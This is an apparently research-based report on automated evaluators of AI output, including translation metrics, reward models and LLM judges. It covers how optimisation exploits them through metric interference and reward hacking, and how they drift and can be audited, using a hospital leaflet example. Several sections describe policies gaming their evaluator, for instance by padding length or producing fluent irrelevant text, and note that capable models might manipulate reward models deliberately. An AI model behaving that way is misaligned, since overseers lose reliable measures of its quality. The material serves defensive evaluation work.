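| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| Sentinel-cand | 0.572 | 0.684 |

COMET-22's deficit shrank from 0.080 to 0.016 against chrF and from 0.140 to 0.070 against GPT-4.1. Tuning may therefore explain most of the deficit against chrF and about half of the deficit against GPT-4.1. These shares are rough because removing systems also changes how hard the remaining ones are to rank, and because Lavie and colleagues inferred which systems were untuned without confirming it.

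Sentinel-cand improved the most. It is a deliberately handicapped metric that scores a translation without using the source text, so probably no one tuned a system on it. But it has the same base model as COMET and was also trained on WMT ratings. The likely explanation is that systems tuned on one trained metric also get inflated scores from similar metrics.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) studied this problem directly in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. They call it metric interference, which happens when developers use the same metric, or a related one, to both improve and evaluate a system. They tested two common ways it arises.

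In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by one of three metrics. Each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection. Filtering also raised scores on most of the other metrics, so the improvement was probably real, but the scores could not show which filter was best.

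The other experiment had a stronger effect. A translation model generated 20 candidates for each text, and one was selected by minimum Bayes risk decoding, which uses a metric to score each candidate against the others and keeps the one with the best average score. The table shows the results for English to Chinese, with the model's ordinary output for comparison.

| Selection by | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | chrF |
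|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 43.23 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 38.91 |

Each metric's score was highest for the translations selected with it, and CometKiwi's score rose in both cases although it wasn't used for selection. Judging by averages alone, COMET and BLEURT seem to work as checks on each other here, but in the other three language directions, selecting with either one raised the other's score. The scores of individual translations were also distorted. When BLEURT was used for selection, COMET scores tended to rise even where chrF showed no change.

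A good translation can use different words from the reference, so falling chrF scores don't prove that the translations got worse. Human ratings from WMT24 are better evidence. A system that used COMET to select its translations came first in every language pair on automatic metrics, but not in human ratings. Pombal and colleagues found the same distortion when they compared COMET with human scores for individual translations.

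Automated judges can also be exploited. When Prometheus 2 selected Chinese-to-English translations, the average score it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the average COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

To correct the inflated scores, Pombal and colleagues trained a model to predict COMET's score from those of several other metrics. They trained it on translations that no metric had selected, then used its predictions in place of COMET's scores when evaluating the tuned system. Across all rival systems, soft pairwise accuracy rose only from 0.8277 to 0.8278. Against strong rivals, where developers most need help, it rose from 0.6775 to 0.6846. Another combination of metrics and training systems reached 0.8656, but the researchers found it by trying many. With only reference-free metrics, the result was 0.8199, slightly worse than uncorrected COMET, so the method would be of little use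 to a hospital without reference translations.

A hospital that fine-tunes COMET on its leaflets faces the same problem. The original COMET is closely related to the adapted version, so it is a poor check on translations the adapted version selected.

### Does a narrow domain raise the risk?

None of this depends on adaptation, since general evaluators also have errors to exploit. There are reasonable arguments on both sides about whether a narrow evaluator is more vulnerable or less vulnerable than a general one.

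The main concern is that narrow data can leave an evaluator scoring longer leaflets above safer ones, and tests on similar leaflets won't reveal this. Optimising a policy against the evaluator is a much harsher test because it rewards every change that raises the score. If the evaluator rewards length, the policy will learn to add it and will soon produce leaflets unlike any the nurse compared.

Adaptation can also shrink the margin between good and bad outputs, as Puri and Prakash's politeness training did. A reward model that prefers the harmful answer in 9.5% of pairs might be good enough for ordinary use, but if a policy produces such answers during training, it will be rewarded for writing more like them.

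On the other hand, an evaluator's errors matter only if the system can produce the outputs it misjudges. Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the damage from selection, training and prompt revision depends on where the evaluator's errors lie and which outputs each method can reach. For example, an evaluator of hospital leaflets may be very bad at judging poetry, but this does no harm if the hospital never asks the system for poetry.

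The formula from Aouad and colleagues also gives some support to the optimistic side. The number of comparisons, M, appears in it only multiplied by p, which represents how well comparisons for one request carry over to others. Requests for leaflets resemble each other far more than requests to a general assistant. If this makes p ten times larger, the hospital needs only a tenth as many comparisons for the same ceiling. However, nobody has measured p for a real deployment.

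Adaptation may also help by bringing the evaluator closer to the outputs it will score. In *RewardBench 2*, some reward models came from a different model family than the policy or had trained on different kinds of prompts. They did well on the benchmark and in best-of-n selection but lagged in reinforcement learning. A reward model trained on the hospital's requests and the drafting model's leaflets would avoid both mismatches, at least at the start of training.

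How easily an adapted evaluator can be exploited therefore depends largely on whether the outputs stay close to its training data. Best-of-n selection only chooses among outputs that the drafting model already produces, so they should usually resemble that data. Reinforcement learning changes what the drafting model writes, and restricting the subject matter does little to limit that change. A leaflet about colonoscopies can still be too long, vague or falsely reassuring, and a narrow evaluator may have learned to reward those faults.

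A direct test would optimise the same policy by the same amount against a general reward model and an adapted copy of it, then have experts rate both sets of outputs blind. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The indirect evidence suggests that an adapted model is fairly safe for choosing among a few drafts but riskier for reinforcement learning, especially if it was adapted on only a thousand or so similar comparisons.

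### Why a more accurate evaluator can train a worse policy

Even perfect in-domain agreement would not show whether adaptation makes an evaluator easier to exploit. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than a much less accurate one.

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. Suppose the drafting model writes three versions of a leaflet, from worst to best. One evaluator scores them 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, in the right order. Another scores them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.6, with the best two swapped. Training on the first evaluator's scores would barely change the model. Training on the second's would push it strongly away from the worst version, so early training may go better with the second evaluator.

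Razin and colleagues measure this by the reward variance, the spread of an evaluator's scores over the outputs the policy is likely to produce for the same request. The lower bound on the time needed to raise true quality by a fixed amount is proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the bound is ten times larger.

Laboratories usually rescale rewards before training, which fixes scores that are uniformly too close together. Rescaling doesn't fix an evaluator that clearly separates good leaflets on one subject from bad ones on another but barely separates two drafts of the same leaflet. An adapted evaluator could easily have this fault if the nurse mostly rated one draft per subject, and an ordinary agreement score wouldn't reveal it.

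The best evaluator also depends on the policy being trained. An evaluator that separates a weak model's outputs well may give nearly equal scores to everything a better model produces. Some of the proofs assume a simplified policy that learns a separate probability for each complete output, but experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. In some cases, a policy trained on an imperfect reward model did better than one trained on the true reward.

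*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a wide spread of scores helps when the outputs differ in quality but does harm when they don't. The researchers asked for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, a question with several correct answers because the tournament has several events. One popular reward model gave correct answers scores from −1.3 to −19.3, and gave one wrong answer −18.8. A policy trained on these scores would learn to favour some champions over others for no good reason. In the hospital, a policy would likewise learn the nurse's minor preferences in wording.

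Their remedy is to group scores that differ by too little to be meaningful and treat each group as a tie. To find these groups, they run the reward model several times with random parts of the network switched off and measure how much each score varies. In tests on following instructions and on mathematics, policies trained on the grouped scores were never significantly worse than those trained on the raw scores, and were often much better. The method needs no retraining, so a hospital could apply it to an evaluator it has already adapted.

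Benchmarks are also an inconsistent guide to results after optimisation. Four of the reward models in *RewardBench 2* differed by almost nine points on the benchmark, but by about two points or less after either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, compared model rankings before and after optimisation. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-n selection and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Both correlations are weak, but those for two older benchmarks were weaker still, between 0.03 and 0.14. A test closer to the deployment seems to help, but it is not enough to choose a reward model for training.

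### Ensembles, limits and separate evaluators

An ensemble combines several evaluators, for example by taking the lowest of their scores. Suppose each of two evaluators has a 10% chance of overrating a certain kind of bad leaflet. If their errors are independent, both will overrate it 1% of the time. If both learned from the same nurse's ratings, they may share the same errors, and both could overrate it close to 10% of the time.

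*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier evidence that ensembles reduce this kind of exploitation (also called reward hacking) but do not eliminate it. It also calls ensembles impractical because organisations typically train only one reward model per domain. As an alternative, it proposes a pessimistic correction to best-of-n selection that works with a single reward model without changing its weights.

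*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* used something similar to an ensemble, combining trained metrics with two language-model judges, partly to offset tuning on any one of them. The task's organisers acknowledge that this has limits because trained metrics' scores often correlate highly, and some teams had used one of the judging methods directly as a reward.

The two groups of evaluators disagreed sharply on Egyptian Arabic. All three trained metrics scored a system with 7 billion parameters well above Gemini 2.5 Pro, while both judges rated Gemini higher. The combined ranking put the small system first and Gemini eighth. Trained metrics may be bad at judging this dialect, so the result doesn't prove that anyone had tuned the small system on them. But averaging several related evaluators gave extra weight to the ranking they agreed on, whether or not it was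 right.

Limiting optimisation takes fewer resources. The hospital can keep n small, or stop training once the nurse's ratings level off. Many laboratories add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but in experiments by Gao and colleagues this worked much like stopping early. The penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. For finer control over selection, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes drawing a random number of candidates each time, and shows that this comes very close to the best trade-off between the evaluator's score and KL divergence.

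These limits reduce the potential gain as well as the risk. Someone also has to find the peak, and they can't do that with the evaluator the hospital is optimising against.

The most important safeguard is therefore a separate evaluator for measurement. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training. The results on metric interference show that the replacement must also be quite different from the metric it replaces. If the hospital selects translations with an adapted COMET, a general judge is a better check than CometKiwi, as long as nobody has used that judge for selection or training. The nurse is a better check than either. Each week, she could compare optimised leaflets with ordinary ones without knowing which is which, and the hospital would keep her ratings out of the evaluator's training data.

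She would also be more likely to notice inputs that get high scores by manipulating the evaluator. Lavie and colleagues report that current translation evaluators can still give good scores to fluent but irrelevant text. An outsider could supply such text, or a policy could find it by chance during training. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might stop holding once models could. Today's models are far more capable, so a laboratory should not use curves from 2022 to decide how much optimisation is safe.

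## How does an adapted evaluator go out of date without anyone noticing?

An evaluator can become less accurate even if nobody optimises a system against it. Suppose the hospital fitted a judge to the nurse's ratings in January and has used it since. By December, its agreement with her could have fallen for any of four reasons.

| What changed | Example | Why the scores still look normal |
|---|---|---|
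| The questions | A new cancer ward orders leaflets on chemotherapy | The judge scores every leaflet, whether or not its training covered the subject |
| The model that writes the responses | The hospital replaces its drafting model | The new leaflets read well, so high scores seem plausible |
| Human standards | After a complaint, the nurse starts to reject leaflets without a phone number | The judge still applies her January standard |
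| The evaluator itself | A supplier updates the model behind the judge | The judge's name and scale stay the same |

A judge's agreement with an expert can fall while its average score stays the same. Say the judge rejected 10 of every 100 leaflets in January, and the nurse would have rejected eight of those and two others. In December it still rejects 10, but she would have rejected only three of those and seven others, so seven bad leaflets now reach patients instead of two. Only her ratings would show this, and the hospital probably stopped collecting them once the judge was in use, since the judge was meant to save her time.

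### Judges trained on older models' responses

Singh and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on new questions and new response models. They simulated the passage of time by sorting nine language models into a weaker group and a stronger group. On DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, the weaker group answered 17–26% of problems correctly and the stronger group 42–50%. The stronger models were mostly newer, although all nine came out within a year of each other.

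Each test item paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, so a judge couldn't choose by recognising one model's style. A judge got credit only if it picked the correct answer in both orders, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. The researchers trained judges on 70,000 such pairs from one group of models. They used three base models and three recipes: imitating GPT-4o's correct verdicts, learning to prefer correct verdicts over incorrect ones, or both.

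Call a judge trained on the weaker group's responses the old judge, and one trained on the stronger group's responses the new judge. The study defines four measures, each a difference between two accuracies:

- FutureProof is the old judge's accuracy on newer responses minus its accuracy on older ones.
- RefreshAdvantage is the new judge's accuracy on newer responses minus the old judge's accuracy on the same responses.
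- BackCompatibility is the new judge's accuracy on older responses minus the old judge's accuracy on them.
- Question generalisation is a judge's accuracy on questions absent from its training minus its accuracy on questions it trained on, with fresh responses in both cases.

The table gives the first three for DeepScaleR, in percentage points.

| Base model | Recipe | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage | BackCompatibility |
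|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Imitation | −4.1 | 0.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Preference | −5.5 | 7.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | −3.2 | 4.0 | −0.9 |
| Ministral 8B | Imitation | −4.0 | 2.0 | −3.3 |
| Ministral 8B | Preference | −1.6 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Ministral 8B | Both | −3.5 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Mistral 24B | Imitation | −0.9 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| Mistral 24B | Preference | −3.2 | 4.4 | −2.3 |
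| Mistral 24B | Both | −6.2 | 5.9 | −2.9 |

All nine old judges did worse on newer responses, but so did the base models before any training as judges. In the raw accuracies that Singh and colleagues report, the untrained models lost 3.5 points on average and the trained ones 3.6. FutureProof therefore seems to reflect mainly how hard the newer models' mistakes are to spot.

RefreshAdvantage is better evidence that a judge has gone stale, because it compares the old and new judges on the same responses. It was positive in every case and averaged about 4 points. But the loss from staleness was much smaller than the gain from training. On newer responses, the untrained Llama model scored 27.8%, the old judge trained with the combined recipe scored 55.3%, and the new one scored 59.3%.

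The new judges were nearly as good as the old ones on older responses, and sometimes better, so a hospital that retrains its judge shouldn't lose much when it scores archived leaflets.

The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, including law and psychology. Old judges lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on newer responses, and retraining added 1.3 to 4.4 points. With about 2,500 pairs in each test, a difference of about a point could be due to chance.

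New questions reduced accuracy at least as much as new models did. On DeepScaleR, accuracy was lower on unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by 4.9 points on average and by 10.2 in the worst case. Untrained models scored almost the same on both sets of questions, so the unseen ones weren't much harder. The judges had apparently learned something about particular problems, perhaps their answers. A hospital that tests its judge only on new leaflets about the same subjects would miss this and overestimate how well the judge will handle a new subject such as chemotherapy.

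All of these questions had known correct answers, so the measurements were unambiguous and retraining was easy. A laboratory can label 70,000 new pairs by comparing each answer with the key. The hospital has no such key for whether a leaflet is too reassuring, so it would need the nurse to label every pair. Nobody knows whether a judge adapted to her preferences would go out of date faster or more slowly than one that grades mathematics.

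### Updating the old judge or starting again

A cheaper option than retraining from scratch is to give the old judge some extra training on newer responses. Singh and colleagues tried this with the preference recipe and concluded that it gives a more balanced adaptation to older and newer responses. Their accuracies on newer responses are less encouraging:

| Base model | Old judge | Old judge with extra training | New judge trained from scratch |
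|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Mistral 24B | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |

Two of the three updated judges barely improved, and all three stayed about 4 points behind the new judges. FutureProof improved in every case, but it measures the gap between accuracy on older and newer responses, so it can also improve when accuracy on older responses falls. Ministral's FutureProof improved only because its accuracy on older responses fell by 1.1 points while its accuracy on newer ones stayed the same.

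The comparison is a little unfair to the extra training, which lasted about 1,000 steps, compared with 2,800 for training from scratch. Longer extra training might have closed the gap. Still, this evidence suggests that a hospital that changes its drafting model should plan to retrain its evaluator from scratch.

### Did trained metrics age too?

Translation metrics may have gone out of date in a similar way. In a discussion of the WMT25 results on Slator's language-industry podcast, Alon Lavie of Carnegie Mellon University said that metrics trained on older data, especially COMET, had underperformed because they had learned the biases of that data.

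Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, showed one way this can happen. Average human ratings at WMT had risen from 0.721 in the 2019 data to 0.749 in the 2021 data. The researchers trained a version of COMET with the year written in front of each translation, then scored the same translations with different years attached. The average score was 0.737 with "2019" and 0.749 with "2021".

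The experiment is artificial because real translations carry no such label, but a metric could pick up the same information from style and learn to give lower scores to text typical of older systems. Lavie's explanation is therefore plausible, but too many other things changed at WMT25 to confirm it. Lavie also noted that the human evaluators had each missed different errors in the harder texts, so their judgments were probably less reliable.

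### People change their criteria as they grade

So far the nurse's standard has stayed fixed, which Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found to be unlikely in *Who Validates the Validators?* They watched nine practitioners use a tool that suggests evaluation criteria, asks the user to grade some outputs as good or bad, and picks the automatic checks that best match those grades. The practitioners were evaluating a language model that extracted names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

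The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they changed those criteria as they graded. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People either added a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output or reinterpreted one they already had. For example, two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

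One participant knowingly gave some outputs bad grades just to be consistent with earlier ones. An evaluator fitted to those grades would learn a standard that the participant no longer held. Another participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

Shankar and colleagues think the criteria would not have settled with more time, because people were adjusting them to the outputs in front of them, and new outputs keep coming. This is an argument rather than a finding, since the study's sessions lasted little more than an hour. If it's right, replacing the drafting model could change both the responses and the standard used to judge them. For example, the nurse might have no rule about false reassurance until a new model starts to write falsely reassuring leaflets.

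This kind of drift is especially hard to notice. If the hospital tests its judge on the ratings it stored in January, the judge will score as well as before, because both reflect the January standard. A better test is to have the nurse rate some of the January leaflets again without seeing her old ratings. Her new ratings won't match the old ones perfectly even if her standard is the same, so the hospital also needs to know how often she contradicts herself when she rates the same leaflet twice within a short period, such as two weeks.

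Comparing a judge with current human ratings can also miss problems. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges at Netflix that check short explanations of why the service recommends a title. In weekly reviews, people kept finding faults that didn't necessarily affect the agreement scores. Some explanations compared two stand-up specials that shared the same tags but came from very different cultural contexts. Others met every required criterion but were still confusing.

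The raters and the judges work from the same guidelines, so they can agree perfectly while both ignore a fault the guidelines leave out. When such a fault recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines and then retune the judges. The hospital could similarly give the nurse a box for anything that bothers her about a leaflet but doesn't fit the form.

### Changes to software, settings and versions

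An evaluator can also change when nobody meant to change it. Zouhar and colleagues scored the same translations with the same COMET model under two versions of the software that runs it:

| Direction | Version 1.1.2 | Version 2.2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.796 | 0.837 |
| English to Chinese | 0.911 | 0.862 |
| German to English | 0.851 | 0.855 |
| Chinese to English | 0.795 | 0.803 |

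The differences go in both directions, so no single correction would fix them. They are also easy to cause by accident. The usual installation command fetches the old version of COMET on a computer that runs Python 3.7, which later versions don't support. If the hospital moved its evaluator to a newer computer, its Chinese leaflets would seem to get worse and its German ones better.

Numerical precision had a more dangerous effect. To save time and memory, an engineer might store a model's weights as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers. Doing this to COMET raised its average score for English to Chinese translation from 0.842 to 0.881, while the share of system pairs that it ranked in the same order as people fell from 93% to 61%. Someone who watched only the average would conclude that the translations had improved. Storing the weights as 16-bit numbers made almost no difference to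 accuracy and was faster on a graphics processor.

Researchers often leave out the details that would reveal such changes. Of 417 papers that Zouhar and colleagues checked, 50 reported COMET scores without saying which COMET model they had used. They released a tool, sacreCOMET, that prints the model, precision and software versions as a one-line signature. A hospital that stores this line with every batch of scores could at least see when any of these changed.

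A signature is less help if the judge runs on a supplier's servers, where the model can change without notice. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes keeping a set of outputs and their human ratings fixed as anchors. The current judge rescores one anchor at regular intervals. A new ward or a new drafting model can't affect these scores, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings shifts, the judge must have changed.

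It is hard to tell when a shift is more than noise. A common approach is to repeat an ordinary significance test every time a new score arrives. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows as the tests are repeated. In Li's simulations of streams where nothing had changed, this approach raised a false alarm in 75% of streams of assistant answers and 67% of streams of summaries.

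Li's alternative works like placing bets that the judge has changed. Each new anchor score multiplies a bet's stake by a number slightly above or below 1. If the judge hasn't changed, the stake stays the same on average, and the chance that it ever grows a hundredfold, which would trigger a false alarm, is at most 1%. There are ten bets because the judge could become stricter or more lenient on each of five criteria. The total chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 10%, no matter how long the monitoring lasts.

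To test this on a real change, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, which moved the average score on each criterion by 0.07 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one rescored for every five items in the stream, the method detected the change in all 60 streams of assistant answers and 50 of the 60 streams of summaries, typically after around 500 items. With 50 anchors and one rescored for every 20 items, it detected the change in only 4 of the 60 streams of each kind. Detecting a small version change therefore takes a fairly large anchor set, but the hospital needs the nurse to rate that set only once.

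Anchors also help identify the other causes of drift. If the judge's scores on the anchors hold steady while its agreement with the nurse on fresh leaflets falls, the questions, the responses or her standards must have changed. Having her rate the anchors again would show whether her standards had changed.

### How many fresh labels an audit needs

Only fresh human labels can reveal a fall in agreement on current leaflets, so the hospital needs to know how many to collect. Suppose the judge agreed with the nurse on 85% of pass-or-fail verdicts when the hospital adopted it, and the hospital wants to notice if this drops to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm (in either direction) and wants an 80% chance of catching a real drop of that size. The standard formula for the number of labels is

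n = [1.96 √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 √(0.80 × 0.20)]² / (0.85 − 0.80)²,

which gives about 430. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. In practice, the hospital would raise an alarm if the nurse agreed with fewer than about 351 of the 430 verdicts, or 81.6%.

At thirty pages a week, she would need more than fourteen weeks for one such audit. Larger drops take fewer labels to detect. Detecting a fall to 75% takes about 115 labels, while detecting a fall to 83% takes about 2,600. The hospital could therefore catch a serious failure within a month, but could rarely confirm a slight decline.

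Even 430 is optimistic, because the formula treats the original 85% as exact. If that figure came from a sample of the same size, each sample would need about 900 labels. Frequent audits also bring back the problem of repeated testing. Twelve independent monthly audits, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 46% chance of producing at least one.

Overall agreement can also hide the errors that matter most. If 2% of leaflets contain a dangerous mistake, a random sample of 430 will include about nine. The judge could miss all nine and lose only two percentage points of agreement. The audit should therefore include extra leaflets from the groups where the judge is most likely to be wrong, such as leaflets on new subjects and those it barely passed.

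Netflix does this on a larger scale. Each week during its tests, Kong and colleagues sampled about 300 explanations. They fixed the shares that the judge had passed at once, passed after revision or rejected, and gave extra weight to new titles. At least three people rated each explanation, and the majority verdict counted as correct.

Netflix scores each rater and the judge against the majority, and raises an alarm if the judge falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater. If three raters score 86, 90 and 94, the threshold is 82. Using the raters' scores to set the threshold avoids raising an alarm just because the week's cases were hard for everyone. But if the raters start to disagree about the standard and score 82, 90 and 98, the threshold drops to 74, so the judge can score lower without raising an alarm just when the standard may be changing.

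The judges stayed above the threshold throughout a five-week trial, so Netflix never had to retune them in response to an alarm. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that five weeks is too short to learn much about drift.

### Retraining schedules

An audit is useful only if the hospital can act on it. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) simulated the whole cycle with automated judges. The judges scored 500 turns of customer-service conversation from 1 to 5, and software periodically revised their prompts to fit the human scores so far. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of high-scoring and low-scoring conversations.

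The table shows how much each method reduced the judge's average error on one of the three types of stream, compared with the original prompt. A negative number means the revised prompt had a higher average error than the original.

| Judge and method | Before the change | Just after | After the next revision | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, new rubric | 58% | −12% | 11% | 25% |
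| GPT-5.4-nano, new prompt and examples | 51% | 21% | 26% | 27% |
| Gemma 4, new rubric | 59% | −11% | 16% | 39% |
| Gemma 4, added rules and examples | 59% | 31% | 46% | 51% |

Before the change, all four methods looked about equally good, and the hospital could not have told from those results that two of them would soon do worse than no adaptation. The revised rubrics had probably become too specialised, although Kleinkop and colleagues say they haven't proved this. Later revisions helped, but none of these four judges regained its earlier level.

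They also compared revising the prompt on a fixed schedule with revising it whenever the average error over recent turns passed a threshold. The most responsive trigger used the last 20 turns and cut the average error over the whole stream from 0.53 to 0.47 points for the rubric method, and from 0.59 to 0.49 for another. The schedule was a weak baseline because its revisions became less frequent over time, and the first one after the change came 51 turns later. The trigger also needed an immediate human score for every turn, which no hospital would have.

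With so few labels, the hospital would do better to react to changes it knows about without collecting 430 ratings, such as buying a new drafting model, opening a ward or rewriting its guidelines. Each is a reason to collect fresh ratings at once and, if agreement has fallen, to retrain. Periodic audits can then look for changes that nobody announced.

Retraining changes the evaluator, so the hospital should score one batch of leaflets with both the old judge and the new one before it switches. Otherwise it may mistake a stricter judge for worse leaflets. Netflix's procedure also has a person review any new rubric before it goes live, and keeps the old one in case the new one is worse.

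## Can domain knowledge be added without losing generality?

An evaluator loses general ability through retraining, so the safest place to put domain knowledge is outside its weights. An expert can write it into the prompt as a rubric and revise it quickly. If a rubric isn't enough, a laboratory can train a small adapter, mix general data into the training, average the weights of two models, or pass the hardest cases to a better evaluator.

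### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one broad judgment with many narrow ones. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) does this for 5,000 health conversations. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which borrows HealthBench's scoring formula, counts 48,562 physician-written criteria in HealthBench, about ten per conversation. A language model decides whether a reply meets each criterion. Each criterion carries points, negative for errors, and the reply's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible.

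Suppose the nurse gives a leaflet 10 points for explaining when to call for help, 7 for naming the medicine to stop and 3 for plain wording, and takes off 10 for a wrong dose. A plainly worded leaflet that explains when to call but doesn't name the medicine scores 13/20, or 0.65. If it also gives a wrong dose, it scores 3/20, or 0.15. The nurse's points already make a wrong dose count for more than a clumsy sentence, so the judge doesn't have to make that comparison.

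In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a rubric-based grader's scores correlated with physicians' scores at 0.54, compared with 0.26 for an ordinary judge, though only two physicians took part. Some of the benefit doesn't require an expert. Feng and colleagues, who built the SAGE consistency test, found that the rate of inconsistent pairs fell by 16.1% when judges wrote their own rubric before comparing answers. Writing the rubric first leaves a judge less room to change its standard from one pair to the next.

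### How closely graders match physicians

HealthBench includes 60,896 verdicts from physicians on whether a reply met a criterion, and uses them to check its grader, GPT-4.1. It measures agreement with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

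*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Its agreement with physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, the same range as physicians' agreement with each other. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 matched or beat the average physician in five of seven themes. Newer open models do about as well. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B, compared with 0.672 for physicians scored against each other. A hospital could run a model of that size on its own machines.

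Physicians are a modest standard, though, since they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas could not explain most of this disagreement. The choice of criterion explained 15.8% of the variation in verdicts and the choice of physician 2.4%, which left 81.8% to the individual case and to chance. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5 but explained only about 3% of the variation. Better-written criteria would probably not make physicians agree much more.

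The check's 60,896 verdicts also cover only HealthBench's 34 general criteria, which apply to many conversations, and not the criteria specific to a single conversation. On the specific criteria, Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1, and the gap varied with the type of criterion, so no single correction would remove it. *EvidenceAgentBench* cites another benchmark where changing the judge moved pass rates by 9 to 22 percentage points for three of four models.

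The prompt matters as well. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, ran five current judges, among them Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on 1,000 HealthBench items. Of six versions of the instructions, HealthBench's official grading prompt did worst, with a macro F1 of 0.619 for the panel's majority verdict. A simple rewrite of the original guidelines reached 0.689. (The sample and the scoring differ from OpenAI's, so neither figure is comparable with 0.709.)

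Han and Kim mainly wanted to know whether a laboratory could repair a rubric without an expert. They had a model rewrite the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rewriting the same number of other clauses produced almost none of this gain, so the choice of clauses mattered. But agreement with human experts didn't detectably change, and on HealthBench neither measure improved. Disagreement among judges may still be a useful way to find clauses that an expert should review, as long as the expert does the rewriting.

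Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) have since released HealthBench Professional, which tests models on clinicians' tasks. In about a third of its examples, physicians deliberately tried to make the model fail. GPT-5.4 now grades the answers, and an answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Rubrics need a length penalty like this because each extra paragraph is another chance to meet a criterion.

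### Taking a rubric to another country

A rubric reflects the assumptions of the place where it was written. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan. Some changes were simple, such as a different emergency number, but others affected the logic of a criterion. In one case about cough syrup, a criterion with only the drug's name replaced would have penalised an accurate statement about the Japanese product's ingredients.

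They graded 18 models with both the adapted rubrics and a plain machine translation of the originals. The two rankings were similar (Kendall's tau of 0.82), but on the criteria that had changed, 17.7% of verdicts flipped, compared with 7.3% when the grader marked the same material twice. The translation would have been good enough for choosing between models, but the hospital, which has to decide about single leaflets, would have got many of those decisions wrong.

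The adaptation required little expert writing. GPT-5.5 searched Japanese medical sources and drafted the changes. Specialists adopted its version for 80.7% of the criteria and rewrote only 4.4% from scratch. Two other physicians, who couldn't see where each criterion came from, approved 93.6% without changes. They objected to 14.1% of the criteria that the specialists had left as plain translations, but to only 5.0% of the adopted drafts. These figures probably overstate the drafts' quality slightly, because physicians who start from a finished draft may overlook what it leaves out. Even so, a nurse can review far more criteria than they could write in the same time.

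### Adapters that start from a shared judge

Zhang (2026), in *Share the Judge, Learn the Deferral*, compared rubrics with specialised adapters on 99,952 examples. The correct rubric added 2.11 points, while splitting the data among eight specialised adapters cost 10.05. (The rubric has to be the correct one for its gain to count as domain knowledge, since any rubric makes the prompt longer and more structured.)

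The adapters may have performed worse because specialising is harmful in itself, or because each had too little data, since an equal split leaves only about 12,500 examples for each. To separate these explanations, Zhang also started the adapters from a shared judge that had already been trained, and this recovered most of the lost performance. These adapters were just as narrow, so narrowness can't have been the main problem. More likely, an eighth of the data was too little for each original adapter to learn the whole skill of judging.

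*JudgePanel* (2026) recommends the same order of work. It trains a general judge first, then adds a small adapter fitted to 200–500 labelled examples from the new domain, leaving the other weights unchanged to preserve general ability. At thirty pages a week, the nurse would need seven to seventeen weeks to label that many examples.

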